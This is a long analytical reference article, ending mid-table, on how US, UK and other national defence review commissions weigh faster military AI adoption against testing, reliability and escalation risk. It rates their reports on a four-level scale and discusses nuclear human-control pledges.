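# How national defence review commissions weigh faster adoption of AI against reliability and escalation risk

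## What defence review commissions do and how their reports can be compared

A defence review commission assesses a country's defence strategy, armed forces or military budget and reports in public. A government or parliament appoints it, with members from outside the ministry of defence. Much of its work concerns force structure, meaning the number and kinds of units, people and weapons that armed forces keep. Governments use commissions to get a second opinion on plans that the ministry would otherwise judge for itself.

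Most recent commissions have urged armed forces to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster. Faster adoption could speed up decisions and put fewer people in danger, but software that works in trials can fail in combat, and quicker decisions can leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Readers can therefore compare the reports by checking whether the commissioners dealt with testing, failure and the risk of a widening war, or treated AI only as a capability to acquire.

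### Four kinds of commission

General strategy reviews have the broadest scope. In the United States, Congress has more than once created a panel to check the National Defense Strategy, the document in which the Pentagon sets its priorities. The most recent, the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, had eight members. The law required them to assess threats, missions, budgets, the size and shape of the forces, and the risks of the strategy itself, along with any other elements they considered appropriate.

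Britain and Australia gave similar work to two or three people instead of a panel. In its terms of reference, *Strategic Defence Review 2024-2025* (2024), the UK government put three outsiders in charge: Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and Fiona Hill. Australia chose Stephen Smith, a former defence minister, and Sir Angus Houston, a former chief of the armed forces.

Budget commissions start with money, but some also consider other parts of defence policy. *The Nagel Commission Report* (2025), by Ofer Shelah, Esteban Klor and Tomer Fadlon of the Institute for National Security Studies at Tel Aviv University, compares three Israeli examples. The Brodet and Locker commissions, which reported in 2007 and 2015, kept mainly to the budget and personnel. The Nagel commission, appointed in August 2024, had to recommend a ten-year defence budget, the forces Israel would need over the same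 decade, and a way for the government to approve and oversee both.

Cross-party parliamentary commissions exist to find terms on which rival parties can agree. Sweden's is the clearest case. All eight parties in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, have seats, and ministries and agencies send advisers, according to the Swedish government's *The Swedish Defence Commission*. Norway's 2021 commission was a hybrid, with a general strategic task and a partly political membership. Its 17 members, listed in the government's mandate, *Forsvarskommisjon* (2021), included party politicians, professors, a trade union leader, an employers' representative and a schoolteacher.

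The only specialist AI commission covered here is the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) they included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The executives brought expertise, but their companies also had an interest in government contracts. The topics the commission had to address included the risks of military use and ethical questions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018).

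Commission reports differ from the strategies that ministries write themselves. In the United States, the commission criticises the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon writes. After Australia's outside review, the government prepared its own National Defence Strategy, as the Prime Minister of Australia announced in *Release of the Defence Strategic Review*. Norway's Chief of Defence submitted separate military advice in the same month as the commission, according to the Norwegian Armed Forces (2023). In Britain the distinction is recent. The UK Parliament noted, before questioning the latest review's three authors, that governments had conducted all earlier defence reviews since the Second World War internally.

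Outside members do not make a commission fully independent. Britain's defence ministry promised its reviewers a secretariat in the ministry's headquarters, and Norway's defence ministry set up the secretariat for its commission. The American commissioners relied on analysts from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. This matters particularly for AI because commissions have no test ranges, so their members learn about failed trials largely from what the armed forces and their contractors choose to show them.

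### Members, timetables and the fate of the advice

Appointment rules shape what a commission can agree on. *These twelve defense experts hope to guide the Pentagon forward* (Defense News, 2017) reports that the chair and the senior opposition member of both congressional defence committees each picked three members of the previous US strategy commission, which gave the parties equal weight. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024) reported unanimously. Unanimity gives advice more force, though it can also encourage members to leave out whatever would divide them. By contrast, five members recorded dissenting views on parts of the Swedish Defence Commission's latest report (2026), and a third of the Nagel commission called for tighter financial oversight of the military than the majority wanted.

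Commissions get very different amounts of time. The Nagel commission had four months, during a war. Australia's reviewers had about seven months, Britain's up to a year and Norway's about sixteen months. The American AI commission worked for more than two years. INSS's researchers doubted that anyone could produce a sound ten-year plan in four months while the war was still changing the threats. Short timetables also make reliability hard to assess, because commissioners can do so only if somebody has already run the trials.

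The reports of defence review commissions are almost always advisory. The Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for US lawmakers, counted 174 congressional commissions created between 1989 and 2025 in *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Congress usually has no duty to act on their work or even respond to it. Supporters value commissions for their expertise and bipartisan credibility, while critics say that lawmakers use them to avoid blame for hard decisions and that their unelected members are not accountable to voters. Congress can give a commission more power, as it did when it arranged for lists of military bases to close automatically unless both houses voted down the whole list, but none of the bodies compared here had anything like that power.

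Several of the 2024 commissioners had served on earlier panels, and the commission wrote that clear past warnings had not fixed the shortfalls. The AI commission issued recommendations every quarter, beginning with *First Quarter Recommendations*, so that they would arrive in time for the annual budget and defence bills. Congress then required the Secretary of Defense to report each year on which recommendations he intended to carry out and to justify rejecting the others, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project that tracks technology policy.

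Other countries link commission reports to policy in different ways. The Swedish government bases its defence proposals partly on its commission's reports, and the commission's cross-party membership secures a majority for those proposals in advance. Norway's government wanted its commission's report as a basis for the next long-term defence plan. Australia's government accepted the public recommendations outright or in principle, according to the lobbying firm Hawker Britton's summary, *Defence Strategic Review*. Israel's prime minister immediately accepted the Nagel commission's interim list of purchases, with no source of funding, but researchers at INSS expected the finance ministry and the defence establishment to settle the actual budget between themselves, as they had before.

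### The states compared, and those left out

The comparison covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, Norway and Sweden. Each has a recent public report that mentions AI, and the reports come from all four kinds of commission.

This choice limits the comparison. All six states are democracies that cooperate closely with the United States, and four belong to NATO. China and Russia, whose decisions would matter most in a crisis with these states, have no comparable body that criticises military plans in public. France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine are also missing. The comparison includes only reports that mention AI, so it cannot show how often commissions overlook the subject.

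### Military AI and the language of risk

AI here means software that performs tasks such as recognising objects, forecasting or planning, usually after learning from data. Armed forces use it in three main ways.

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes options or targets to the people who decide. One example is a program that scans drone video, marks vehicles and suggests to an artillery officer which to strike first. The officer may come to approve its suggestions without adequate checking, a tendency known as automation bias. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An old and fairly simple example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on radars it detects. In logistics, AI might predict from engine data which helicopters will soon need a new gearbox. The same error rate is much more serious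 in targeting, where a mistake can kill a family, than in maintenance, where it grounds a helicopter.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. Suppose a program correctly labels 95 per cent of tanks and 95 per cent of civilian vehicles in clear daylight. On a road with 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, it will flag on average 9.5 tanks and 49.5 civilian vehicles, so only about one flagged vehicle in six is a tank. Although the 95 per cent figure is accurate, an officer who took it to mean that 95 of every 100 flagged vehicles were tanks would be badly wrong.

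A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong. For instance, a program trained on summer photographs might mistake a snow-covered tractor for a rocket launcher. Test and evaluation means running trials to establish whether a system works as required, and judging the results, both before and after it enters service. Testers of this program would use winter images it had never processed, add decoys, and repeat the trial after each software update.

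Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line the actor did not know mattered. American destroyers risked this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine surfaced without firing. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act that caused it. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have if tensions had been higher.

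Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. It is absent when two states keep all their missiles at known sites within reach of a single enemy salvo, because whichever side waits may lose them all. If both move their missiles to submarines that the other cannot find, the advantage of striking first largely disappears.

### Levels of treatment

Reports differ in how far they go in addressing a risk, and a four-step scale makes the differences easier to see. For example, a hypothetical report might recommend: "Within two years, the army should give every artillery brigade AI software that proposes targets." The risk is that the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

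| Level | What the commissioners add about the risk |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing. |
| Named | "Such software can misidentify vehicles." |
| Assigned | "The army's test centre should measure how often the software misidentifies vehicles." |
| Binding | "No brigade should receive the software until the test centre has confirmed, in summer and winter trials, that errors are below a fixed limit." |

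At the third level, the commissioners assign the risk to a body or propose a rule to govern it. At the fourth, they attach money, a deadline or a condition for fielding. "Binding" describes the recommendation's content, not its legal force, since a government can still ignore it. Money counts only if it is meant for dealing with the risk, so a grant for general AI research does not raise the level. A phrase such as "responsible use" counts at most as naming a risk.

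Each risk gets its own rating, so one report can reach "binding" on testing and "absent" on escalation. The ratings are this reference's own interpretation, since no commission used the scale. Readers could disagree with them, especially over whether a vague instruction to "the ministry" assigns a risk to anybody. The scale measures how far commissioners went in addressing a risk, not whether their remedy would work. A tight deadline for trials, for example, could make the trials worse.

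### What silence can show

A rating of "absent" is the easiest to get wrong, because some published reports are shorter than the originals. Australia's government received a full classified review in February 2023 and released a less detailed version in April. The public version of the Nagel report omits the specific projects that the commission ranked. Norway instead required a report that it could publish in full, even though the members would read classified material. A gap in that report is stronger evidence that the commission did not address a topic, but only if the reader has the whole text and not the short English version that the Norwegian Defence Commission (2023) prepared for readers abroad.

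A commission's mandate can also explain why its report omits a topic. The British government placed other areas of national security policy outside the review and presented new technology as an opportunity for modernisation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Lord Robertson later told MPs that the reviewers were "living within the envelope" of their terms. Norway's government, by contrast, asked about both the opportunities and the challenges of technology. Australia's *Terms of Reference for the Independent Leads of the Review* (2022) mention technological disruption but not AI. Mandates only partly explain omissions, however, because the American, British, Australian and Norwegian ones all left members free to raise further issues.

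A commission may leave out a risk because another body or existing legislation already covers it. Congress gave nuclear weapons policy to a separate panel, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' announcement of its members, so a general commission might leave nuclear escalation to that panel. Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI in the United States since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill, so commissioners may see no need to repeat what the law already requires.

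A report's silence about the dangers of AI is evidence of neglect mainly when the commissioners press for a particular use of it, had room to discuss the dangers of that use, and could not point to another body or rule that deals with them. Even then, it is evidence only about the published advice, since members may have raised the dangers with ministers in private.

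## United States: general defence commissions and a specialist AI commission

The 2024 report of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy runs to well over a hundred pages and uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" four times. One use is in the list of abbreviations, and another is in a footnote quoting Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, on members of Congress who wanted tighter export controls on AI than her budget could support. The other two are in the commission's own advice. In the summary, it lists AI, drone swarms and hypersonic weapons among the technologies that the armed forces should adopt faster. In the chapter on innovation, it calls for new operational concepts, or worked-out ideas of how forces will fight, that make use of AI.

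Related words turn up about as rarely.

| Word | Uses | Context |
|---|---|---|
| "artificial intelligence" | 4 | Technologies to adopt; operational concepts; a quotation on export controls; abbreviations |
| "autonomous" | 4 | The Replicator drone programme (twice); operational concepts; doubts about the Navy's interest in uncrewed vessels |
| "test" | 6 | Trying out new technology (three times); trying out a new kind of programme team; the name of a budget category (twice) |
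| "escalation" | 2 | One comparison with the Cold War, which appears in the summary and again in the chapter on money |

Word counts can miss dangers that commissioners discuss in other terms, so related passages also need checking. The commissioners repeated the Pentagon's list of threats that cross borders, which included instability caused by technological advance, but then discussed pandemics and extreme weather and did not return to technology. They warned that enemies can make it harder for commanders to get accurate information. They also accepted, in half a sentence, that some military equipment needs higher reliability than commercial products because it has to work in harsh places or because lives depend on it. In the rest of that sentence, they asked for a review of the barriers to using commercial products and software in defence, and for fewer barriers where possible.

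The commissioners' most careful judgement of any software concerned the Readiness Decision Impact Model, a planning tool that predicts how sending units abroad now will affect what the armed forces can do later. They found it immature because it did not yet cover forces in every domain (land, sea, air and so on), which made its predictions less useful, and they urged the Pentagon to improve it. They were therefore able to ask whether a program was good enough for the decisions that rest on it, but they never asked this about AI.

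### Speed, drones and risk aversion

The commissioners mainly wanted AI to speed up decisions. They wrote that new concepts should "harness opportunities provided by the speed of rapid decisionmaking". In the same passage they asked for concepts that complete the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, and that consider how conventional and nuclear forces work together. If American forces decide faster and mix conventional with nuclear operations, an opponent may have less time to work out which kind of attack is coming, but the commissioners did not discuss this escalation risk.

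They had an excuse on nuclear issues, which they largely left to the separate panel on nuclear weapons policy that had reported in October 2023. That excuse does not cover conventional war fought at machine speed, which was clearly part of their own subject.

The commissioners praised Replicator, an initiative the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Its leaders deliberately bypassed the usual planning and purchasing process and created no new "program of record", the established budget line that normally carries a weapon from development to purchase. The commissioners credited Replicator with showing that the Pentagon could buy quickly, streamlining requirements, building trust with Congress and encouraging innovation in industry. They wanted the Pentagon to record the lessons and repeat the approach with less attention from its leaders.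 None of these benefits concerns how well the systems worked. Replicator was less than a year old, so there was probably little performance to report, but that is itself a reason to hesitate before copying it. The commissioners also backed the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and urged the Navy to buy more uncrewed vessels.

They blamed slow progress on a "culture of risk avoidance". By risk they mostly meant the chance that a purchase would arrive late, cost too much or be cancelled. They wanted procurement officials to feel more pressure to bring equipment into service quickly, and less pressure to prevent cost overruns above all else. They also urged Congress not to focus its oversight on failures, and to push the Pentagon to take risks.

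Much of this is sensible procurement advice, since a department that dreads a cancelled contract will buy little that is new. The commissioners also wanted contracts that let the Pentagon stop an unsuccessful programme early or change its technical approach, which would help after a bad trial. But software that mistakes an ambulance for a missile truck is a different kind of failure, and members of Congress who followed the advice literally would scrutinise both kinds less closely.

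The commissioners did not explore how two of their technical recommendations would affect testing. They wanted the Pentagon to separate software from hardware so that it could upgrade systems more often. An update can change how a program behaves, so more frequent updates would require more frequent trials or leave more software untested. They also suggested focusing testing and performance requirements on the large "prime" contractors rather than on smaller suppliers. This would spare small firms a burden that keeps some of them out of the market. A prime contractor can test the whole system together, but it may know little about the data a supplier used to train its recognition software.

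The commissioners did ask for one kind of trial. They wanted more Americans in Ukraine to learn from the war and to "proactively field and test new technologies on the modern battlefield". War exposes systems to real jamming and decoys, which no test range can fully imitate. But it is a poor way to measure error rates, because nobody controls the conditions and often nobody can check afterwards what a burnt-out vehicle had been.

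The commissioners were impatient because they were not confident that the United States would win a regional war against China, and they took seriously President Xi Jinping's order that the Chinese armed forces be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. If war came that soon, American forces would have to fight mostly with what they already had. On this view, a drone that works tolerably in 2026 is worth more than one that works well in 2032, and each month of trials weakens deterrence a little. The argument assumes that commanders could depend on hurried systems in combat, but without trials they would not know whether they could, and weapons they distrust may not deter an enemy.

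### Why the 2024 commissioners left failure out

The mandate from Congress partly explains this. Lawmakers asked about the Pentagon's efforts to develop "new and innovative operational concepts" and did not mention AI, testing or escalation. That steered the commission towards innovation, although its members were still free to discuss failure.

The witness list suggests the same conclusion. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy met the president of Shield AI, which makes software that flies aircraft autonomously, and the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large Pentagon contracts, as well as dozens of generals and officials. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon's operational test office, which judges weapon trials independently of the people who buy the weapons. It sometimes gives only the most senior person at a meeting, so a tester may have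 attended without being listed. Still, the commissioners' long list of references contains neither the 2021 report of the specialist AI commission nor Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons.

The best defence of the commissioners' silence is that the directive already set a rule for testing autonomous weapons, so they may have regarded the matter as settled. But they pressed for particular uses of autonomy, had room to discuss the dangers and did not point readers to the rule. On the levels of treatment, their report rates "absent" for both AI failure and escalation caused by AI. It uses the word "escalation" twice, only to say that today's danger resembles that of the Cold War.

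### The 2018 commission and the budget commission

Half of the 2024 commissioners had also served on the 2018 strategy commission. By their account, the 2018 commission warned that American military superiority had eroded "to a dangerous degree", recommended that the defence budget grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation, and criticised a lack of fresh thinking about operational concepts. The 2024 commissioners repeated this last criticism and proposed AI as part of the remedy. The fate of the earlier warnings may help explain why they worried more about delay than about haste.

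The Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform had a narrower subject, how the Pentagon plans and spends its money. It published its final report, *Defense Resourcing for the Future*, in March 2024. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy consulted the budget commission's members and took up its advice on continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that continue funding when Congress has not passed a budget. These laws typically forbid the Pentagon to start new programmes or raise production. Between the 2010 and 2024 fiscal years the Pentagon spent 1,793 days under them, almost five years. The budget commission wanted Congress to permit new starts and higher production during these periods, under defined criteria.

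Reforms of this kind could speed up testing as well as procurement, although the strategy commissioners treated them only as a way to adopt technology faster. A new test range or software evaluation programme also counts as a new start, so under the existing rules a stopgap law can delay it for as long as it delays the drones. Whether the reform improved reliability would depend on what the Pentagon chose to start first.

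### The AI commission and justified confidence

Three years earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had discussed failure and escalation at length, but its final report of March 2021 also contains some of the strongest calls for faster adoption by any American commission. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* set the goal of an "AI-ready" Department of Defense by 2025. It defined this as a force whose members have basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition does not require the software to be adequately tested.

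The commissioners expected AI to change how forces find and strike targets. At the time, data usually passed from a sensor through a series of people to an available weapon. AI would automate some of these steps and later combine many sensors and weapons in a web. The commissioners predicted that this would be faster, identify targets more accurately and reduce harm to civilians. They told senior leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies", and gave the Pentagon until the end of 2021 to set performance goals for AI readiness and design a network linking all the armed services.

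NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that AI systems which often fail will lose the backing of the leaders who choose them, the people meant to operate them, the lawmakers who pay for them and the wider public. On this reasoning, faster adoption depends on reliability, and much of the supposed conflict between the two disappears. The argument is persuasive where failures are visible, but weaker for secret operations, where the people who could withdraw their support may never learn that a system chose the wrong target.

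The commissioners took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. Its central idea is that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the evidence they need about it. A mechanic who can inspect an engine before replacing a part can therefore accept weaker evidence than an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a strike. The commissioners expected the people in charge to ask in each case how much confidence is enough. They gave no figure, and a single figure for all uses would make little sense.

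The commissioners then described how AI fails. Programs that classify images produce false alarms and miss things. They are often "brittle" near the limits of what they can handle, and those limits are hard to predict. Opponents can also attack them. The commissioners conceded that scientists understood less about why, when and how AI fails than about the limits of other systems. They asked the government to spend more on research into robustness and into ways for users to check whether a program is working as intended.

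They did not expect to eliminate failures, so they also wanted designs that limit the damage. In a targeting program trained only on summer photographs, one component would raise an alarm if incoming images differed too much from the training data, and another would check the results before passing them on. A monitor would watch the whole system while it ran, but engineers would have to protect the monitor too, because an enemy could attack the system through it. The documentation would state what task the developers had built the program for and what data they had used, and it would require new trials before a unit used the program in a different setting.

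People are a further source of error. The commissioners noted that people trust machines too much in some situations, which is known as automation bias, and too little in others, and that nobody had good ways to measure how well a person and a program perform together. An operator can also receive so much information that they miss the important part. The commissioners recommended a long-term research programme on human–machine teams, continual trials with the people who would use the systems, clearer policies on who does what, and training throughout each organisation.

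The commissioners found that testing methods designed for older systems could not show that AI would perform as intended, and that agencies lacked common measures of trustworthiness. They concluded that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing, which they called a priority and a hard problem. They recommended that the Pentagon build a culture of continuous testing, supply tools across the department and update its physical and virtual test ranges. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, should provide standards and performance measures and refresh them regularly.

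In 2021 only the Pentagon had a dedicated official for responsible AI, and employees elsewhere in the national security agencies usually did such work part time and as volunteers. The commissioners also recommended a full-time senior official in each critical agency and in each armed service, audits and reviews of high-risk systems, and a way for individuals to raise concerns about irresponsible development. These proposals form an unusually full account of what can go wrong, much fuller than that of any general strategy commission in the United States.

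### Four judgements on autonomous weapons

The commissioners sounded more relaxed in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. They offered four judgements:

1. Armed forces have used autonomous and AI-enabled weapons lawfully and can go on doing so, provided that a human commander or operator authorises the use and that the weapons are "properly designed and tested".
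2. Existing Pentagon procedures are capable of ensuring that the United States fields safe and reliable weapons of this kind and uses them lawfully.
3. There is little evidence that competitors of the United States have equally rigorous procedures.
4. A global ban would be wrong.

The second judgement is hard to reconcile with the call for an entirely new type of testing. If older methods cannot show that AI will work as intended, existing procedures seem unable to ensure that the weapons are reliable. The judgement could still hold if "procedures" means rules about when a weapon may be fielded, rather than testing techniques. A rule that forbids fielding a weapon before adequate trials protects soldiers and civilians even when nobody yet knows how to run the trials, because the weapon has to wait. But this works only if officials are willing to keep weapons waiting, and the same commissioners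 were telling them to accept more risk. Chinese and Russian military procedures are largely secret, which weakens the third judgement, because an outsider would lack evidence of good procedures whether or not they existed.

The commissioners nevertheless gave escalation a prominent place, warning that unchecked global use of these weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". Their first recommendation was that the United States should state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, repeat this in its next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic account of nuclear policy), and press Russia and China for similar commitments. Their second was that it should discuss AI and crisis stability in its existing strategic dialogue with Russia and set up an equivalent with China, which had resisted American attempts to start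 one for nearly a decade.

NSCAI saw an opening for talks with Chinese officials because Chinese experts had recently taken an active part in unofficial discussions on the safety of military AI. It wanted American officials to explain how unsafe systems could cause unintended escalation, press for rigorous testing, and compare views on where a conventional war might suddenly escalate. These talks could later become a standing forum for practical confidence-building measures.

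The other three recommendations concerned standards, verification and proliferation. The commissioners wanted the United States and its allies to agree on how to develop, test and use these weapons. They wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to look for ways to show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing secrets, since no one could yet verify an arms control agreement on AI weapons. They also called for research into features that stop unauthorised users from operating or reprogramming a weapon. They admitted, though, that makeshift weapons assembled from commercial parts would be very hard to control.

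### Would a pledge on nuclear weapons help?

The commissioners thought a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would be stabilising, even though they accepted that nobody could verify it. They described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does. But they also argued that a country confident that its rivals were not automating nuclear launch would have less incentive to do so itself. That argument fits a different game, because in a prisoner's dilemma cheating is the better choice even against a rival known to be honest.

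They described something closer to what game theorists call an assurance game. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values the outcome at 4 if both sides keep humans in charge, 3 if it automates alone, 2 if both automate and 1 if only the rival does. Let *p* be the country's estimate of the probability that the rival keeps humans in charge. Keeping humans in charge is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Keeping humans in charge is worth more whenever *p* is above one half. A pledge that moves the estimate from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change the decision, even though nobody can verify the pledge.

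If the value of automating alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Automating is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than holding back, so a pledge makes no difference. The recommendation is therefore useful if governments would automate launches only because they fear others will, but not if they want an advantage. Fear seems the more plausible motive, since few leaders would gladly hand over such a decision. NSCAI did note an exception, which is that leaders might trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order, and a political agreement would do little to reassure them.

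The pledge also covers only who authorises a launch, not where the information behind that decision comes from. The commissioners believed that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors, partly because this could eliminate false detections. A president who launches in response to a false alarm from such software has still made a human decision. Requiring human authorisation therefore protects much less against a president who acts on a false alarm than against a machine that starts a war by itself.

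### Ratings

| Risk | Commission on the National Defense Strategy, 2024 | NSCAI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails or misidentifies targets | Absent | Assigned |
| Operators trust AI too much | Absent | Assigned |
| AI escalates a conventional conflict | Absent | Assigned |
| A machine launches nuclear weapons | Absent | Binding |

NSCAI is rated "binding" in the last row because its members made human authorisation a condition of any nuclear use and tied the public statement of this to the next Nuclear Posture Review. The rating is slightly generous, since they treated this as existing American policy that needed emphasis. On failure, they named the bodies responsible for the work, but their published summary includes no deadline, funding or condition for fielding. Their adoption goals, by contrast, had dates of 2021 for the network design and 2025 for readiness.

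### What governments adopted

The recommendation on nuclear authority was the most successful. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" took this promise further than the commission's proposal, which covered only the authorisation. How much further is unclear, because officials could disagree about which information is critical. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in 2022.

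Congress followed with a defence law, enacted in December 2024, that made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A policy statement in law is weaker than a prohibition with penalties, but it is harder for the next administration to drop quietly than a sentence in a Pentagon document.

China took longer to commit to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control in Lima that November. The commission had called for this commitment from China and had correctly expected it to be unverifiable. Russia did not join either statement. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia, which the commission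 had thought would be the easiest channel to use, after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states later endorsed it. The first version included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which the drafters removed before opening the final version for endorsement that November. The declaration is not legally binding. The Pentagon also revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept its requirement for rigorous and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The revision is consistent with the commission's judgement that American procedures were basically sound, though auditors would have to determine whether the testing itself was adequate.

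Statements about nuclear weapons were the easiest of the commission's proposals to adopt because they confirmed existing American policy, required no new test ranges and delayed no weapon. Governments adopted them first, but that is not much evidence that they took the rest of the advice as seriously.

### The critics and the commission's answers

Some of the sharpest criticism came before the final report. In September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence responded to the commission's request for public comment with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The first two are non-profit organisations concerned with threats to humanity, and the third is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. All three work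 on the dangers of AI, so their concern was predictable, but they did not oppose military AI as such and wanted the United States to invest and keep its lead.

The three organisations objected in particular to the commission's finding, in its interim report, of an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding" of safe and reliable AI because it could protect Americans and reduce civilian casualties. They feared that political and military incentives "could favor expediency over safety" once the acceleration began. They wanted the Pentagon to reward people who search for flaws, for example by deliberately attacking a system before an enemy does, and to hold accountable those who undermine its safe use. They also wanted developers to define and justify each use of a system before building it, and the Pentagon to write safety standards into its purchasing rules.

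The organisations worried that automated systems on two sides could react to each other within fractions of a second and produce a "flash war" before any leader understood what was happening. They also worried that foreign governments might treat a large swarm of drones aimed at people as a weapon of mass destruction. They therefore asked for more hotlines between senior officials, new procedures for calming a crisis quickly, human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, and safety talks with rivals as well as allies.

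The final report, about five months later, met several of these requests, although the commission may already have been moving that way. It called for human authority over nuclear weapons, talks with Russia and China, technical standards and a standing group of experts to advise agencies on responsible AI. The commission had suggested a version of the expert group in early 2020, and the three organisations had supported it.

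NSCAI disagreed with the critics on two points. The critics had asked the president for a new executive order on autonomous weapons and wanted the State Department to study the consequences of international rules, including a possible ban. NSCAI replied that existing procedures were capable of the task and declined to support a ban, adding that allies who joined a treaty against such weapons might find it harder to fight alongside American forces. The commission also left the worry about incentives unresolved. A channel for employees to raise concerns is useful, but it does little to offset the pressure on senior leaders who are told to accept more risk and have deadlines to meet.

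The report's reception partly supports the critics. *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, a 2021 article on the government technology news site FedScoop, reported that the main message of the more than 700 pages was that the government must field AI quickly (DOD is the Department of Defense). Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defence, condensed the advice into four pillars, which were leadership, talent, hardware and investment, and did not include testing. A reporter's summary is not a fair measure of a long document, and Work's list was meant for a short meeting. But busy officials and lawmakers mostly encounter reports through summaries like these, and both left out the chapter on justified confidence.

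Opponents of autonomous weapons went further than the three organisations. In January 2021 Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, told Reuters that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would only encourage arms races. Work replied in the same report that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and that there was a moral imperative at least to pursue this hypothesis. He was more cautious than the commission's chapter on warfare, which predicts that AI will bring greater accuracy. Testing his hypothesis would require comparing the error rates of machines and soldiers under the same conditions, and the Pentagon would first need the new kind of testing that the commission had asked for.

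## United Kingdom: the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 and the parliamentary inquiries on military AI

In the United States, a specialist commission wrote at length about how AI fails, and the general commission that followed barely touched the subject. Britain has had a similar split, except that the cautious report, *Proceed with Caution*, came from a House of Lords committee, which published it in December 2023 and focused on AI in weapons. Eighteen months later, the Strategic Defence Review, written by three outside reviewers and covering all of British defence, called greater use of AI and autonomy an "immediate priority".

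### How the reviewers worked

Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general, led the review, working with General Sir Richard Barrons, a former commander of Britain's joint forces, and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy scholar known for her work on Russia. According to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), they gathered evidence in the summer of 2024 and asked the Ministry of Defence to respond to a series of propositions about British defence. That autumn, 27 panels with more than 150 experts in total tested the ministry's answers. About 1,700 individuals and organisations sent in over 8,000 responses. The government published the review in June 2025 and accepted all 62 recommendations.

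Robertson told MPs that the reviewers had been "to some extent part of the Government machine", according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). They met the defence secretary almost every week. But he said the ministry gave them any information they wanted, however secret. They could therefore have asked for the results of failed AI trials.

### What they proposed

The reviewers' central proposal for AI is a "digital targeting web", a network that connects sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the armed services. A ship or satellite might find a target, and a commander could then choose between an F-35, a drone and a cyberattack to disable it. AI would help sort the data and speed up the choice. The reviewers expected the network to make the armed forces more precise and lethal, and wrote that its existence would itself help deter enemies.

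| Proposal | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Digital targeting web | More than £1bn | First usable version in 2026, delivery in 2027 |
| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | No figure | Initial operation by February 2026 |
| Protected fund for defence AI | No figure | None |
| UK Defence Innovation, a body to find and buy commercial technology | At least £400m a year | December 2025 |
| Digital Warfighter group, specialists who deploy alongside front-line troops | No figure | July 2026 |
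| Novel technologies | At least 10 per cent of the equipment procurement budget each year | New purchasing system by March 2026 |
| Automation of personnel, finance and commercial work | No figure | At least 20 per cent by July 2028 |

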